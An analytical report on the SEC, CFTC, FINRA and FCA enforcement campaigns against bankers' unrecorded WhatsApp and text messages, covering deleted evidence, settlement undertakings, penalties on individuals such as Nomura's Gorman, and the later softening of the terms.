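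Deleting messages hides them from investigators only if everyone in the conversation deletes their copy. The Bank of America desk head seems to have understood this, because he asked brokers to delete theirs, and the broker he called complied. Nobody at Senvest appears to have asked others to do the same, so the SEC could use messages on other devices to confirm that the officers' phones had deleted required records.

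Detection therefore depended heavily on someone else keeping a copy, a safeguard that would be missing if an executive were typing to an AI model. If the third party in the JPMorgan investigation had deleted its messages, the CFTC might have had no reason to ask about personal phones there. The agencies relied less on this kind of luck once firms were sampling their own staff's phones, but sampling only works if the sender or the recipient has kept the message.

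### What the missing messages cost other investigations

When JPMorgan settled, Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said the agency had already seen violations committed through unofficial channels. The orders give mixed evidence of how much the missing messages hampered particular investigations.

JPMorgan acknowledged that the SEC had permanently lost some evidence, which is one of the clearer cases. Bank of America found at least one message that it should have produced in response to an earlier CFTC subpoena but had not. It also admitted that it could not confirm it had fully answered any of the CFTC's previous subpoenas, because some employees routinely deleted business messages. The amount missing is therefore unknown, and the problem affects every investigation in which the bank had supplied documents.

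The SEC found only that Senvest had "likely deprived" it of messages sought through requests and subpoenas, and did not name an investigation that was harmed. The Wells Fargo order does not mention any harm to another investigation.

The Nomura deletions come closest to a case where the missing messages might have proved serious misconduct. The CFTC had subpoenaed Trader A over potentially manipulative trading in February 2015. Its description of him matches John Patrick Gorman III, a Nomura managing director whom the agency sued in 2021. The CFTC alleged that Gorman, trading from Tokyo, manipulated the published price of dollar interest-rate swaps so that Nomura would profit on a separate swap with a bond issuer. It also alleged that he deleted WhatsApp messages about his trading and falsely told the agency he had preserved them.

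Christy Goldsmith Romero, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote that the messages a Nomura trader deleted included incriminating statements about trading (*Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero Regarding Holding Wall Street Accountable*, 2022). Copies must have survived, or someone must have described the messages, for the agency to know this.

On 1 September 2026, the CFTC settled with Gorman over the evidence and dropped its claim that he had manipulated prices, so that claim never reached a verdict (Perera, 2026, *CFTC Drops Swaps Manipulation Claim In Deal With Ex-Trader*). The court order found that he had made false statements, for which he must pay $90,000, and the agency cannot bring the manipulation claim again (Investment Executive, *CFTC sanctions cover up, dismisses crime*).

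The reports of the settlement do not include the CFTC's reason for giving up the claim, so it is unclear whether the deletions worked. The agency may have lacked the deleted messages, or it may have had them and judged that they would not persuade a court. The trades were also more than eleven years old by then. The case shows that an investigator can punish someone for lying about missing messages without establishing what the messages would have proved.

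In the orders against Bank of America, Nomura, Wells Fargo and Senvest, neither agency identified a fraud that unrecorded messages had concealed. This is only weak evidence that there was none, since staff would be most likely to delete the messages most likely to reveal a fraud.

### How high the findings reached

Goldsmith Romero held the banks' top executives (the "C-suite") responsible. She wrote that a common theme of the September 2022 cases was senior executives who told staff to use unauthorized channels and delete messages, and that some executives had lied to the CFTC and the SEC. "Tone at the top must change on Wall Street," she wrote. She feared that new technology would tempt people to evade the rules again. She also rejected the explanation that staff had merely picked up the habit of texting during the pandemic, because much of the conduct was older. The evidence supports her,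 as the Bank of America desk began texting in about 2015 and the JPMorgan WhatsApp group dated from 2019.

Her claims about senior executives go further than the findings she used as examples. At Bank of America, the person who told others to delete messages ran one trading desk, and at Nomura it was a senior trader. Both had authority or influence over others, but neither order describes a member of the C-suite giving such an instruction. Her broader point, that a bank's leaders are responsible for a ban that everyone ignores, does not depend on executives having done so. But that point is a judgment about how leaders should run a bank, and it does not show what they wrote themselves.

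The agencies' standard wording also reveals little about what senior staff did at any one firm, because lawyers reused it in order after order. The CFTC says each of its September 2022 orders found unapproved messaging by employees "at senior levels", and it used the same words about Piper Sandler two years later. The SEC's order against JPMorgan, which NYU's *J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* quotes, also uses them. The orders against JPMorgan, Bank of America, Nomura and Wells Fargo all refer to supervisors as "the very people responsible for supervising employees". The counts of messages and phones are more informative, as are job titles where the agencies gave them.

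The most senior large-bank employee whose role appears in these findings is Bank of America's co-head of global rates trading. Someone in that job runs a large business but is probably two or three levels below the chief executive. The SEC did not give the titles of the three Senvest officers. At an investment adviser, "senior officers" could well include the chief executive.

The orders against Bank of America, Nomura and Wells Fargo do not describe any messages by a chief executive, though the chief executives may still have texted about business. The CFTC's rules focus on messages about trades, which a bank's chief executive rarely makes, and the samples included traders and other staff registered for the derivatives business. The orders also do not report whether anyone examined a chief executive's phone. The cases are good evidence that managers broke a rule they were supposed to enforce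 and that investigators could catch them, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone checked the chief executives.

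## Who was punished, and what did firms have to change?

In their off-channel settlements, the SEC and CFTC fined companies and made them overhaul how they kept messages. Individuals mostly faced punishment from FINRA or their employers. FINRA suspended some brokers and the chief executives of at least two small firms, and some banks cut employees' pay. However, the CFTC sued one managing director, Nomura's John Patrick Gorman III.

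### What JPMorgan agreed to do

JPMorgan's $125 million settlement with the SEC included undertakings, which are promises to do something beyond paying. The bank had to hire an outside compliance consultant acceptable to SEC staff, and its board's audit committee had to oversee the work. The managers who had run the old system therefore did not control the review, although the consultant still worked for the bank.

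The consultant had to review the bank's policies, training, surveillance of staff messages and the technology it used to capture them. Staff had to certify in writing every quarter that they were following the rules. JPMorgan had found none of the violations through its yearly attestations, and asking every quarter would not make staff much more likely to answer honestly. The certificates are probably more useful after a bank has found an unrecorded message some other way, because an employee who has recently signed one can hardly claim not to have known the rule.

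The consultant also had to check whether the bank's penalties for offenders were consistent "across business lines and seniority levels". Of the bank's undertakings, this one dealt most directly with senior staff. A bank has reasons to be lenient with a managing director who brings in large clients, and without an outside reviewer few people could compare the director's penalty with a junior trader's. But a bank could pass the check by being equally lenient with everyone, for example by sending the whole trading floor a written warning.

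JPMorgan had to adopt the consultant's recommendations or propose equivalent ways to fix the same problems.

### How the terms spread, and then softened

The SEC used much the same terms for the firms that followed. In *SEC Off-Channel Communications Settlements*, Robert Cook, FINRA's chief executive, and Greg Ruppert, who runs its supervision of member firms, counted 77 FINRA members that settled between 2021 and 2024. They wrote that the consultant had to return a year after reporting to assess the firm's archiving, and that the firm's internal auditors had to do a separate audit. Firms also had to tell the SEC when they disciplined employees over off-channel messages.

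The undertakings also disqualified broker-dealers from FINRA membership, which they need to stay in business. The disqualification is automatic when the SEC orders a broker-dealer to comply with undertakings. The firm must apply to remain a member and accept a plan for heightened supervision. The SEC reviews FINRA's decision to keep the firm, and FINRA later examines whether the firm is following the plan.

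FINRA had typically handled fewer than five such applications a year from other SEC settlements, so the off-channel cases brought it more than fifteen years' worth. It wrote a standard plan, cut the number of follow-up examinations and put a time limit on the supervision, which is normally indefinite. The limit was six years, according to Simpson Thacher's *SEC Denies Motions Challenging Settlement Terms for Off-Channel Communications* (2025). The disqualification seems to have meant a long period of extra oversight, with little threat of expulsion.

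In January 2025 the SEC dropped most of these terms for the last twelve firms. A&O Shearman's *SEC Enters Into Off-Channel Settlements With Twelve Additional Firms* lists the terms the SEC dropped and kept. The SEC still censured the firms, as BCLP's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Sweep Continues* notes.

| Term | Most settlements, 2021–2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside compliance consultant | Yes, with a second assessment after a year | No |
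| Audit by the firm's own auditors | Yes | Yes |
| Reports to the SEC on staff discipline | Yes, for two years | No |
| Written certification that the firm had done the work | Yes | Yes |
| New application for FINRA membership | Yes, for broker-dealers | No |
| Heightened FINRA supervision | Yes, for broker-dealers | No |

The loss of the consultant matters most for the discipline of senior staff. The January firms still had to assess their own cases of non-compliance, but no outsider had to compare how they treated senior and junior offenders. Internal auditors usually report to the board's audit committee, which gives them some independence from management, but they remain employees of the firm. Without the discipline reports, the SEC would also no longer routinely learn whether a firm had punished anyone.

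### The firms that wanted the lighter terms

Sixteen firms that had settled earlier, including Ameriprise, LPL, Raymond James and Osaic, soon asked the SEC to modify their orders to give them the same deal, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Denies Bid to Modify 16 Firms' Texting Fine Orders* (2025). They wanted a single audit in place of the two-year consultant process, and an end to the discipline reports and FINRA's heightened supervision. They did not ask for lower fines. They had presumably already paid those, while the undertakings still required money and attention.

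In April 2025 the SEC voted two to one against giving the firms more lenient settlements. The majority wrote that "settlor's remorse" was no reason to reopen a deal the firms had accepted. Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented, arguing that the SEC had not explained why firms with the same violation should face such different burdens. She would have made the undertakings voluntary for all of them. The Bond Buyer's *SEC denies motions from firms seeking more lenient settlements* reports that she also pointed out that the terms had varied even before January 2025, for instance for municipal advisors. The SEC turned down a second group of firms in June 2025. Peirce's resignation took effect on 2 October 2026, leaving two commissioners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026).

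Apex Clearing, a broker-dealer that had settled in August 2024, challenged the refusal in a federal appeals court and lost. Apex compared itself with the firms that settled in January 2025. In *Apex Clearing Corporation v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), the Fifth Circuit held that the right comparison was with other firms that had asked for modifications, because the court was reviewing only the SEC's refusal to modify a settlement. By that comparison the SEC had been consistent, because it had always required a significant change in circumstances. Apex had not shown that the later settlements made its own undertakings unworkable or harmful to the public.

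The ruling shows that a company cannot easily escape continuing obligations on the ground that its regulator has since become more lenient towards others. However, the court did not decide whether the SEC had a good reason to be more lenient in January 2025, and its opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later panels.

FINRA gave the earlier firms part of what they wanted. Its rules did not allow it to cancel their supervision plans, but after the SEC's April refusal, Cook and Ruppert announced that FINRA would reduce the plans to two requirements. Firms would have to complete the SEC's undertakings and send FINRA their certifications that they had done so. One reason for the reduction was fairness, since investment advisers that had settled similar cases with the SEC never faced the membership process. FINRA also argued that the SEC's decision to spare the January firms suggested the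 additional supervision might be unnecessary.

FINRA has continued to bring its own cases against firms. It settled with one where more than 50 current and former employees, including senior managers, had discussed investment banking business on unapproved platforms (FindKnowDo, *Firm Settles Charges for Off-Channel Communications Failures*). In March 2026 it fined a San Francisco broker-dealer $600,000. Days earlier, FINRA's chief executive had said that a case of this type would indicate a "real breakdown" in oversight (Jarvis, 2026, *FINRA Fines Broker-Dealer $600K For Off-Channel Violations*). His remark suggests that FINRA now intends to leave minor lapses alone.

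### Chief executives of small brokers

FINRA has punished a chief executive personally over unrecorded messages. Bingshan Song ran Velox Clearing, a Miami firm, from February 2021 to May 2025. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Sanctions Clearing Firm Exec for Sending Thousands of WeChat Messages* (2025) reports that the firm failed to capture and review his WeChat messages. FINRA fined Song $25,000 and suspended him from the industry for a month. For another four months he could not act as a principal, someone registered to supervise others. Song neither admitted nor denied the findings, and stayed at Velox as chief strategy officer.

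Dawson James Securities, a Florida broker-dealer, failed to preserve and review more than 10,900 business texts that at least 27 people sent or received. FINRA fined the firm $500,000 and suspended its chief executive, Robert Dawson Keyser Jr, for one month, according to Global Relay's *FINRA fines Dawson James for not retaining business-related texts*. Global Relay sells message archiving, so it has an interest in publicising such cases.

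These suspensions were short and the firms were small. The chief executive of a small firm may personally deal with clients and approve the compliance system, which makes it fairly easy to connect the missing messages to them. At a large bank, several layers of managers and a compliance department separate the chief executive from any particular trader's messages. The two cases show that a regulator can hold a chief executive responsible, but they are weak evidence that it could do so at JPMorgan.

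### Brokers who texted clients

The duty to archive messages belongs to the firm, but FINRA has also charged a person who sent them. Rozof, a broker at Harley Capital, texted about business on a personal phone and never gave the messages to the firm. FINRA charged Rozof with causing the firm to keep incomplete records, which broke FINRA's recordkeeping rule and its general rule on professional conduct. The penalty was a 45-day suspension and a $10,000 fine, according to FX News Group's *FINRA suspends former Harley Capital rep for using personal phone*.

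InvestmentNews' *Finra targets broker over WhatsApp misuse* (2024) reports a similar case, in which FINRA fined and suspended Ariel Rivero for using WhatsApp with six customers while he worked for Jefferies in Miami. It describes "a handful" of such cases over the previous couple of years, whereas hundreds of staff had broken the policy at Nomura alone. In at least one case, the missing records did cover up another breach. Hampshire (2025), in *$15,000 FINRA fine for concealing profit-sharing via off-channel communications*, reports that Daniel Michael Roper, formerly of Charles Schwab, had concealed an unauthorized profit-sharing agreement in thousands of texts and emails. FINRA fined him $15,000 and suspended him.

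FINRA's harshest sanction in these cases was for refusing to cooperate. Jay Zornes spent eleven years as a representative at Cambridge, which let him resign in May 2025 while it investigated whether he had used unapproved email addresses and a text number with clients. FINRA asked him for documents and testimony, and he refused. It barred him from the industry in January 2026, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Cambridge Advisor Barred Over Off-Channel Communications Probe* (2026). He accepted the bar without admitting or denying the findings. The threat of a bar gives most brokers a strong reason to hand over their phones, but it puts less pressure on someone who is near retirement or whose messages would reveal more serious misconduct than unapproved texting.

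### The trader the CFTC sued

The CFTC brought its case against Gorman in February 2021, ten months before the JPMorgan settlements. The CFTC (2021) claimed that he had manipulated swap prices, and quoted a text in which he told a colleague that he had chosen an American broker because he cared only "who can move the screen the quickest". He also told his supervisor by text that he would get the price lower.

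The CFTC accused Gorman of lying about how he used WhatsApp, as well as about the messages he had deleted. According to FX News Group's *CFTC stands by price manipulation allegations against Nomura trader*, the agency told the court that he had claimed under oath to use WhatsApp with colleagues only socially, when he had discussed the disputed trade there.

The case ended in September 2026 with a $90,000 penalty for the false statements alone. David Miller, the CFTC's enforcement director, said the outcome showed "zero tolerance" for lying to investigators, Investment Executive reports. The penalty probably looks small to a managing director at an investment bank. A trader deciding whether to delete messages would also notice that the CFTC dropped the more serious charge, whatever its reason.

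### Pay

Employers imposed the largest penalties on individuals. Morgan Stanley, which had paid regulators $200 million, took between a few thousand dollars and more than $1 million from each penalized employee. The Irish Times' *Morgan Stanley hits bankers with $1m penalties for messaging breaches* (2023) describes a points system that took into account how many messages a banker had sent, the banker's seniority and any earlier warnings. Depending on the amount, the bank recovered past bonuses or held back future pay.

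Morgan Stanley declined to comment, so the evidence comes from anonymous sources. Nguyen and Azhar (2023) confirmed the range for Reuters through two sources, and Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley Fines Its Bankers Over Messaging Breaches* (2023) cites another person familiar with the matter. Bloomberg called Morgan Stanley the latest bank to make individual staff bear some of the cost, which implies that other banks had already done so.

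A $1 million deduction is eleven times what Gorman owed the CFTC and forty times Song's fine. The bank could also set penalties more precisely than a regulator because it had each employee's warnings and pay on file. Seniority presumably raised the penalty, which would make the system stricter on senior staff than the SEC's test of consistent treatment required.

Deutsche Bank is the clearest example of top executives at a large bank losing pay over unrecorded messages. Its management board agreed as a group to a €75,000 cut to their 2021 bonuses, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Morgan Stanley Fines Some Staff $1M Over Messaging Breaches* (2023), which does not link the cut to any message a board member sent. The cut was far smaller than the largest penalty Morgan Stanley imposed on a single banker.

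It is harder to tell how many people lost their jobs. The Bank of America desk head resigned in 2022. Firms that settled before 2025 reported discipline to the SEC, but those reports were not public announcements, so outsiders cannot easily check whether firms punished managing directors as severely as junior staff.

### Why regulators charged firms instead of executives

Part of the reason is that the law makes firms easier to punish than employees. The SEC's rule requires the broker-dealer to keep business messages, so an employee who texts a client does not personally break it. The SEC can penalize the firm by showing that a required message is missing. To penalize the employee, it would generally have to prove aiding and abetting, which means showing that the person knowingly or recklessly helped the firm break the rule.

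This obstacle is real, but many of the senior staff in these cases would have struggled to use it as a defense, because they had signed attestations about the policy and some of them enforced it. FINRA's case against Rozof also shows that a regulator with a suitable rule can charge the sender directly. The SEC and CFTC could have asked for such a rule, or sued a few of the worst offenders to set an example.

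Speed probably mattered more. The SEC's off-channel campaign was a "sweep", which a former enforcement director described as a group of actions brought at once against parties with similar violations. According to Apex, the SEC offers standard settlements in a sweep and refuses to negotiate them. Companies usually accept, since they can pay the fine and carry on. An individual whose career is at risk has much more reason to fight. The SEC settled with 92 groups in about three years, while the CFTC took more than five and a half years to finish its case against Gorman. But that case also involved alleged manipulation, and one about texting alone would probably have been quicker.

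There is also a good argument for blaming the companies, which wrote the policies, chose the technology and decided whether anyone would check phones. Goldsmith Romero wrote that in several instances a bank did not take the matter seriously even after the CFTC had raised it. When hundreds of employees ignore the same rule, punishing a few of them would be arbitrary, and a fine on the company gives its board a reason to fix the system.

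The main argument against fining only companies is that their shareholders pay. A large bank's owners are mostly funds and ordinary investors who sent none of the messages and could not have known about them. If Morgan Stanley had taken $1 million from each of 50 bankers, it would have recovered a quarter of what it paid the regulators, and its shareholders would have borne the rest. A defender could reply that shareholders also gained from years of spending little on compliance, and that they can press the board to cut executives' pay. But that pressure has to pass from investors to the board and then to managers before it reaches the employees sending the messages, and it can weaken at each step.

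When the CFTC settled with eleven banking groups in September 2022, Johnson (2022), in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson Regarding CFTC Orders*, hoped the message would be that "there will be serious consequences for bad actors". Every party she listed in the settlements was a company. The Bank of America settlement left out the desk head, even though the CFTC had found that he ordered deletions. It seems unlikely that he was left out because what he knew was hard to prove. When a regulator penalizes only the company in a case like that, the company decides what happens to the person, and a chief executive would have far more influence over that decision than a desk head.

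## Did senior staff start using recorded channels?

Banks have improved how they record messages since the fines began, but nobody seems to have published how many of their senior staff switched to the recorded channels. The closest measurement comes from an August 2025 report by a British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), on eleven wholesale banks, which serve companies, funds and other banks. Directors or more senior staff committed 41% of the breaches for which the banks reported the person's rank.

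### What the British banks reported

The FCA's rules resemble the American ones. A bank must record messages about arranging or dealing in investments, and must take reasonable steps to stop staff from discussing such business on channels it cannot record. For its *Multi-firm review into off-channel communications* (2025), the FCA asked the banks about their policies and for their own counts of breaches over the previous 12 months, but did not examine anyone's phone.

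Three banks reported no breaches. The other eight reported 178, of which three banks accounted for 131. The three banks with no breaches were all small and the three with the most were all large, according to *Has off-channel gone off the boil*, a commentary on the review by the law firm HSF Kramer.

HSF Kramer also reports 32 breaches by vice presidents, a middle rank in banking. The *Regulatory Update* from NICE Actimize, which sells surveillance software, reports 67 breaches at director level or above. The FCA's percentages exclude people with no defined rank, such as contractors, so the last two rows of the table are estimates worked back from the 41%.

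| Rank | Breaches | Share of those with a rank |
|---|---|---|
| Director or above | 67 | 41% |
| Vice president | 32 | 20% |
| More junior staff | about 64 | 39% |
| No defined rank | about 15 | not counted |

The FCA did not report how many people the banks employed at each rank, so the 41% does not show whether directors were more likely than others to break the rules. A director would have been nearly three times as likely as a junior colleague to appear in the count if directors made up 20% of staff, but equally likely if they made up 41%. Directors also deal with more clients than junior staff do, so they have more occasions to text.

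Some of the breaches were probably trivial. The banks counted violations of their own policies, which can be stricter than the law. A bank that bans all work texts might count a text about a meeting time, which the FCA's rules do not cover. The FCA did not say how many of the 178 breaches also broke its rules.

The 178 breaches that eleven British banks together found in a year also look few next to the American cases. At Wells Fargo, a sample of 13 phones led investigators to more than 100 other employees. Either conduct had improved greatly by 2025 or the banks were catching only a small share of breaches, and it is impossible to tell which from their own counts.

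The FCA review shows that some senior staff were still using unrecorded channels more than three years after JPMorgan's settlement. Christopher Collins, a lawyer quoted in Katten's *Christopher Collins Comments on FCA Review of Off-Channel Communications*, argued that technology alone was not enough, because breaches had persisted despite two years of better controls. His reading is fair, but the breaches could have persisted at a much lower level than before.

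The banks also told the FCA that their penalties for offenders could range from a reminder of the policy to smaller bonuses and dismissal, but the FCA found no evidence that any bank had used the most severe ones. A director at one of these banks would have had less reason to fear punishment than a banker at Morgan Stanley, which took more than $1 million from some employees.

### Why a rising count can be good news

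Suppose a bank with 1,000 staff catches 20 employees using unrecorded channels one year and 60 the next. The number caught depends on how many employees use those channels and what share of them the bank detects. The table lists three very different combinations of the two that would each produce the second year's 60.

| | Staff using unrecorded channels | Share the bank catches | Breaches reported | Expected finds in a random check of 100 phones |
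|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200 | 10% | 20 | 20 |
| Second year, conduct worse | 600 | 10% | 60 | 60 |
| Second year, detection better | 200 | 30% | 60 | 20 |
| Second year, both better | 120 | 50% | 60 | 12 |

In the last row, reported breaches tripled even though 40% fewer people broke the rules. The FCA likewise warned that, in its own figures, a high number may mean a bank detects breaches well and a low one does not show that its controls work.

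A random check of phones would distinguish between these explanations because it does not depend on how well the bank's surveillance works. The bank would have to choose the names at random, use the same method every year and give no notice. With 100 phones, a rise from 20 offenders to 60 would be unmistakable, but a fall from 20 to 12 could easily be chance, so the bank would need a larger sample to show a modest improvement.

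Random checks would also show how much the bank's ordinary surveillance misses. If surveillance had already flagged six of the 20 people a check found, it was catching roughly 30% of offenders, and the bank could scale up its yearly count to match.

If 50 of the 1,000 employees were managing directors, a random sample of 100 phones would include about five of theirs, too few to support any conclusion about senior staff. The bank would have to check all 50 managing directors' phones. Someone outside their chain of command would probably have to do the checking, and the bank would need a contractual right to inspect personal phones. Senvest had a right of inspection but never used it to check compliance.

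A check of the sender's phone would still miss deleted messages. Inspectors could look for settings that erase messages automatically and ask a few clients and brokers for their copies of the messages, but neither step would catch everything.

There is no reliable starting point for such a comparison either, since the phone samples in the American settlements may not have been random.

### What banks adopted

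Broadly, banks could either forbid business on private apps or make the apps recordable. Maurin (2023) reported in *Clients versus compliance* for Risk.net that most banks had chosen an outright ban, while some were looking for technology to monitor private messaging. A ban costs little, but JPMorgan, Bank of America and Senvest all had one while their staff were texting about business.

Banks usually use a vendor to record messages on private apps. The employee uses a special version of WhatsApp or a separate business number, the client keeps using the ordinary app, and the vendor copies both sides of the conversation into the bank's archive. This lets a banker legally answer a client who prefers WhatsApp, which removes the most reasonable excuse for using a personal account.

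By 2025 the British banks were combining the two approaches. They had approved more apps for staff to use, and most gave company phones to people who dealt with clients. Some chose brightly colored phones so a personal one would stand out on a trading floor. Some barred staff from putting personal numbers in directories and out-of-office replies, which is one way clients get them. The banks had also updated their surveillance software to spot "channel hopping", when someone on a recorded channel suggests moving the conversation elsewhere.

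*FCA finds senior managers among those breaching communication policies*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters, says that British banks made their improvements after high-profile fines in other jurisdictions. The timing suggests that the American fines changed what banks bought and what they wrote into their policies, even outside the United States. The FCA did not name the eleven banks, so some may belong to groups that had paid those fines.

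The recording tools do not always work. Some banks told the FCA about outages, missing data and delays, and one transcription service was largely inaccurate. The FCA warned that poor service can discourage staff from using recorded channels at all. A managing director whose approved app drops messages can easily switch to a personal phone.

Firms did become better organized, according to City AM's *Banks struggle on compliance with staff Whatsapp bans*, which appears to draw on a survey by Global Relay, which sells message archiving. The share of firms without a clear plan for off-channel messages fell from 25.6% to 7.8% in a year, and 79.1% used surveillance technology. These figures are based on what firms said they had, and managing directors can ignore even a clear plan.

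Giving staff recorded channels does not show that they use them. Bank of America's swaps traders had phones that the bank could monitor but kept texting from their own. Answering the question for senior staff would require data on how many managing directors had switched on the approved app, how often they used it, and whether their use rose after their bank's settlement.

Some banks probably have much of this information. The FCA found that the large banks with the most thorough internal reporting tracked whether staff had activated their company phones and how much they used them, and recorded breaches by job title. Its review included no usage figures by rank.

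Two of the eleven banks were already looking for staff who used approved apps much less than their peers did. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) similarly recommends that American brokers watch for a drop in someone's activity on a channel they used to use. These checks need no access to personal phones, and they apply to a managing director as easily as to a clerk. Comparing staff with their peers works badly when a whole desk has moved to unrecorded channels, as 20 people on JPMorgan's credit desk did, because each of them looks normal beside the others.

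### What FINRA has found since

FINRA's recent cases come from inspections and investigations, so they do not depend on firms being willing to count their own breaches. Three of them involved senior people.

| Firm | Fine | Dates of conduct | Unrecorded messages | Senior people involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velox Clearing | $1.3m, partly for other failings | Jan 2019–Feb 2024 (whole case) | More than 10,000 | Chief executive |
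| Benjamin F. Edwards | $750,000 | Oct 2019–Dec 2023 | At least 3,560 | One senior executive |
| Velocity Capital | $125,000, partly for other failings | Not stated in FINRA's summary | Hundreds | Several principals |

Velox's management knew staff were using WeChat and text messages, according to GRC Report's *FINRA Hits Velox Clearing with Penalty after AML & Surveillance Breakdowns*. ThinkAdvisor adds that the chief executive, Bingshan Song, belonged to WeChat groups where staff discussed risk controls and customers' trading, and that he took no reasonable steps to supervise them even after compliance staff raised concerns. *Velox Clearing Fine*, from the surveillance vendor SteelEye, gives the dates. The fine covered weak controls against money laundering as well as the messages.

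In the Edwards case, FINRA (2026) found that at least five brokers had texted about business, including to take customers' investment instructions and give them advice. The firm employs about 560 registered representatives (Nicholson, *FINRA Fines St. Louis-Based Broker-Dealer $750K Over Texting, Discovery Violations*). Five is under 1% of them, but the firm had no process for monitoring texts, so far more of them could have done so.

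The conduct at Benjamin Edwards lasted until December 2023, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA fines Benjamin Edwards $750k over text message failures* (2026). So for two years, while competitors were paying large, well-publicized fines, the firm did not check whether its own staff were doing the same thing. It had also received its own warning in 2019, when arbitrators sanctioned it over missing texts. It later hired a consultant, required regular certifications and strengthened its monitoring.

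At Velocity Capital, a New York firm, supervisors knew that at least seven people, including principals, were using unapproved channels. FINRA (2026) found that some representatives had copied supervisors on business emails sent from personal accounts. The supervisors did not raise the matter with everyone involved, and they did not check whether the practice had stopped. The case number begins with 2020, so the investigation may have started before the first fines.

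These cases show that fining large banks did not stop off-channel messaging at every smaller firm, but they are poor evidence of a trend. FINRA chose whom to investigate, and it publishes cases years after the conduct. None of the conduct in Velox or Edwards is known to be later than February 2024, so the two cases cannot show what happened after the SEC's campaign ended in January 2025. The same problem affects an October 2025 case reported by Corporate Compliance Insights, in which FINRA fined and suspended a former Wells Fargo Advisors broker who had sent off-channel messages and deleted the evidence.

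FINRA's annual oversight report is more recent but less precise. It lists failures that inspectors keep finding, such as firms that do not look for signs of off-channel messaging or whose procedures do not specify which apps staff may use. FINRA does not report how many firms had each problem, so the list does not show how common each one is. Some firms had also failed to archive messages sent on channels they had approved, so staff use of approved apps does not prove that their messages were recorded.

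### The study nobody seems to have done

No academic study appears to have compared conduct, trading or customer complaints before and after the fines. The fines would suit such a study because the agencies imposed them on different banks at different times. A researcher could compare the number of archived texts per managing director at a bank fined in September 2022 and a bank that settled in August 2024. If the fines moved senior staff onto recorded channels, that number should have risen sooner at the first bank.

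The comparison would probably understate the effect, because every bank heard about JPMorgan's fine in December 2021 and many probably tightened their controls long before their own settlements. Truist did so after reading the orders against other firms. Public data on trading or complaints would be a weaker substitute, since complaints might rise after the fines if better records helped customers prove them.

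The main obstacle is that the archives are confidential. The SEC may be better placed than any researcher to answer this, because most settlements before 2025 required consultants' assessments and discipline reports, which cover dozens of firms over several years. The SEC could publish totals by rank without naming a firm or an employee.

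## Were the fines fair, and do the rules still stand?

The SEC has disowned its campaign against unrecorded messages, but the rules behind it are still in force. The SEC (2026) called the cases a misallocation of resources and criticized their legal reasoning in its enforcement results for the year to September 2025, published in April 2026. Federal courts have been more sympathetic to the cases. In 2026, a judge in Illinois refused to dismiss a recordkeeping charge that the defendant had called too vague, and an appeals court left the tougher settlements in place.

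The critics have a fair point that the SEC charged careful firms along with careless ones and that the settlements had unequal terms. Their claim that the missing messages did no harm is weaker.

### Could any firm have complied?

Qatalyst Partners, a San Francisco investment bank, seems to have tried harder to prevent unrecorded messages than most of the firms the SEC charged. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Qatalyst Partners LP* (2024), the bank told staff as early as 2008 not to use unapproved channels for business. In 2017 it gave them a texting service that saved copies of messages, and from 2020 it required everyone to have a company phone. The phones archived messages with business contacts and let staff keep private ones separate. Between 2012 and 2023 Qatalyst disciplined at least 17 people, at all levels of seniority, for breaking its messaging policies.

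A few staff, including senior leaders, texted about business on their own phones anyway. Qatalyst found the messages in an internal investigation, disciplined the people involved and reported itself in March 2024. The SEC imposed no fine, but it censured the bank and required it to admit that it had broken the law. It faulted Qatalyst for not monitoring staff enough to ensure that its policies "were always being followed".

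Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, then the SEC's two Republican commissioners, objected to the word "always". In a joint statement quoted in Radical Compliance's *Another Take on Messaging Apps*, they wrote that the SEC was equating reasonableness with perfection and that firms did not seem to have "an achievable path to compliance".

A firm's efforts to comply are no defense to the recordkeeping charge, but the SEC had also charged Qatalyst with failing to supervise its staff, and that charge depends on whether the firm's system was reasonable. Peirce and Uyeda were right that no system can make every employee follow a policy all the time. Morgan Lewis's *The SEC's Recent Off-Channel Communications Settlements Create More Uncertainty* (2024) adds that the SEC never explained what more Qatalyst should have done.

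Qatalyst reviewed messages on its approved platforms but did not monitor apps such as WhatsApp on personal phones. It found the violations by collecting data from a sample of staff. A firm that sampled phones every year would probably have a much stronger case that its system was reasonable. Peirce and Uyeda asked how such monitoring would fit with privacy and employment law, a fair question because personal phones also hold messages to doctors and family.

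They also asked whether the rules should stop capturing "the modern-day equivalent of oral chatter". Bankers now settle by text what they once settled in corridor conversations, which Rule 17a-4 never required anyone to record. But an exemption would be hard to write. The WhatsApp group on JPMorgan's credit desk discussed investment strategy and client meetings, which might pass for chatter if spoken but are also what an inspector would want to read about.

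The large banks are harder to excuse than Qatalyst. Bank of America, for example, found a problem among its senior traders in 2018 and did not follow it up, so it matters little whether perfect compliance was possible.

The Qatalyst case may also have discouraged self-reporting. Morgan Lewis concluded that a firm that reports itself will almost certainly face an investigation and a public order. Self-reporting made sense for a bank that expected a $10 million fine, but a careful firm that finds a handful of texts might do better to discipline the senders and not report the texts.

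Radical Compliance, a blog for compliance officers, agreed with the two commissioners about "always" but doubted that the SEC would write a clearer rule. It argued that recent Supreme Court decisions had made agency rules easier to challenge, so the SEC had little reason to write one when most firms would settle anyway.

### Did the missing messages harm anyone?

The SEC's current leaders mainly object that the cases protected no one. Uyeda called the penalties "astonishing" in 2024, according to Law360's *SEC's Uyeda Criticizes 'Astonishing' Texting Probe Fines*. Paul Atkins, who became the SEC's chair in 2025, told the Financial Times that a regulator should not have acted this way, as Choe and Patrone report. Peirce told an industry conference in 2026 that the sweep was an example of what the agency should not do, according to Katten's *SEC Commissioner Peirce Addresses Industry at SIFMA's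 Compliance and Legal 2026*.

The SEC adopted the criticism in its fiscal 2025 results. It wrote that its 95 off-channel actions, along with some cases about crypto firms and the definition of a dealer, "identified no direct investor harm" and "produced no investor benefit or protection".

The claim about direct harm fits the agencies' main orders, which do not name a client who lost money because a text was missing. The claim about benefit is much broader, and the SEC offered no evidence for it.

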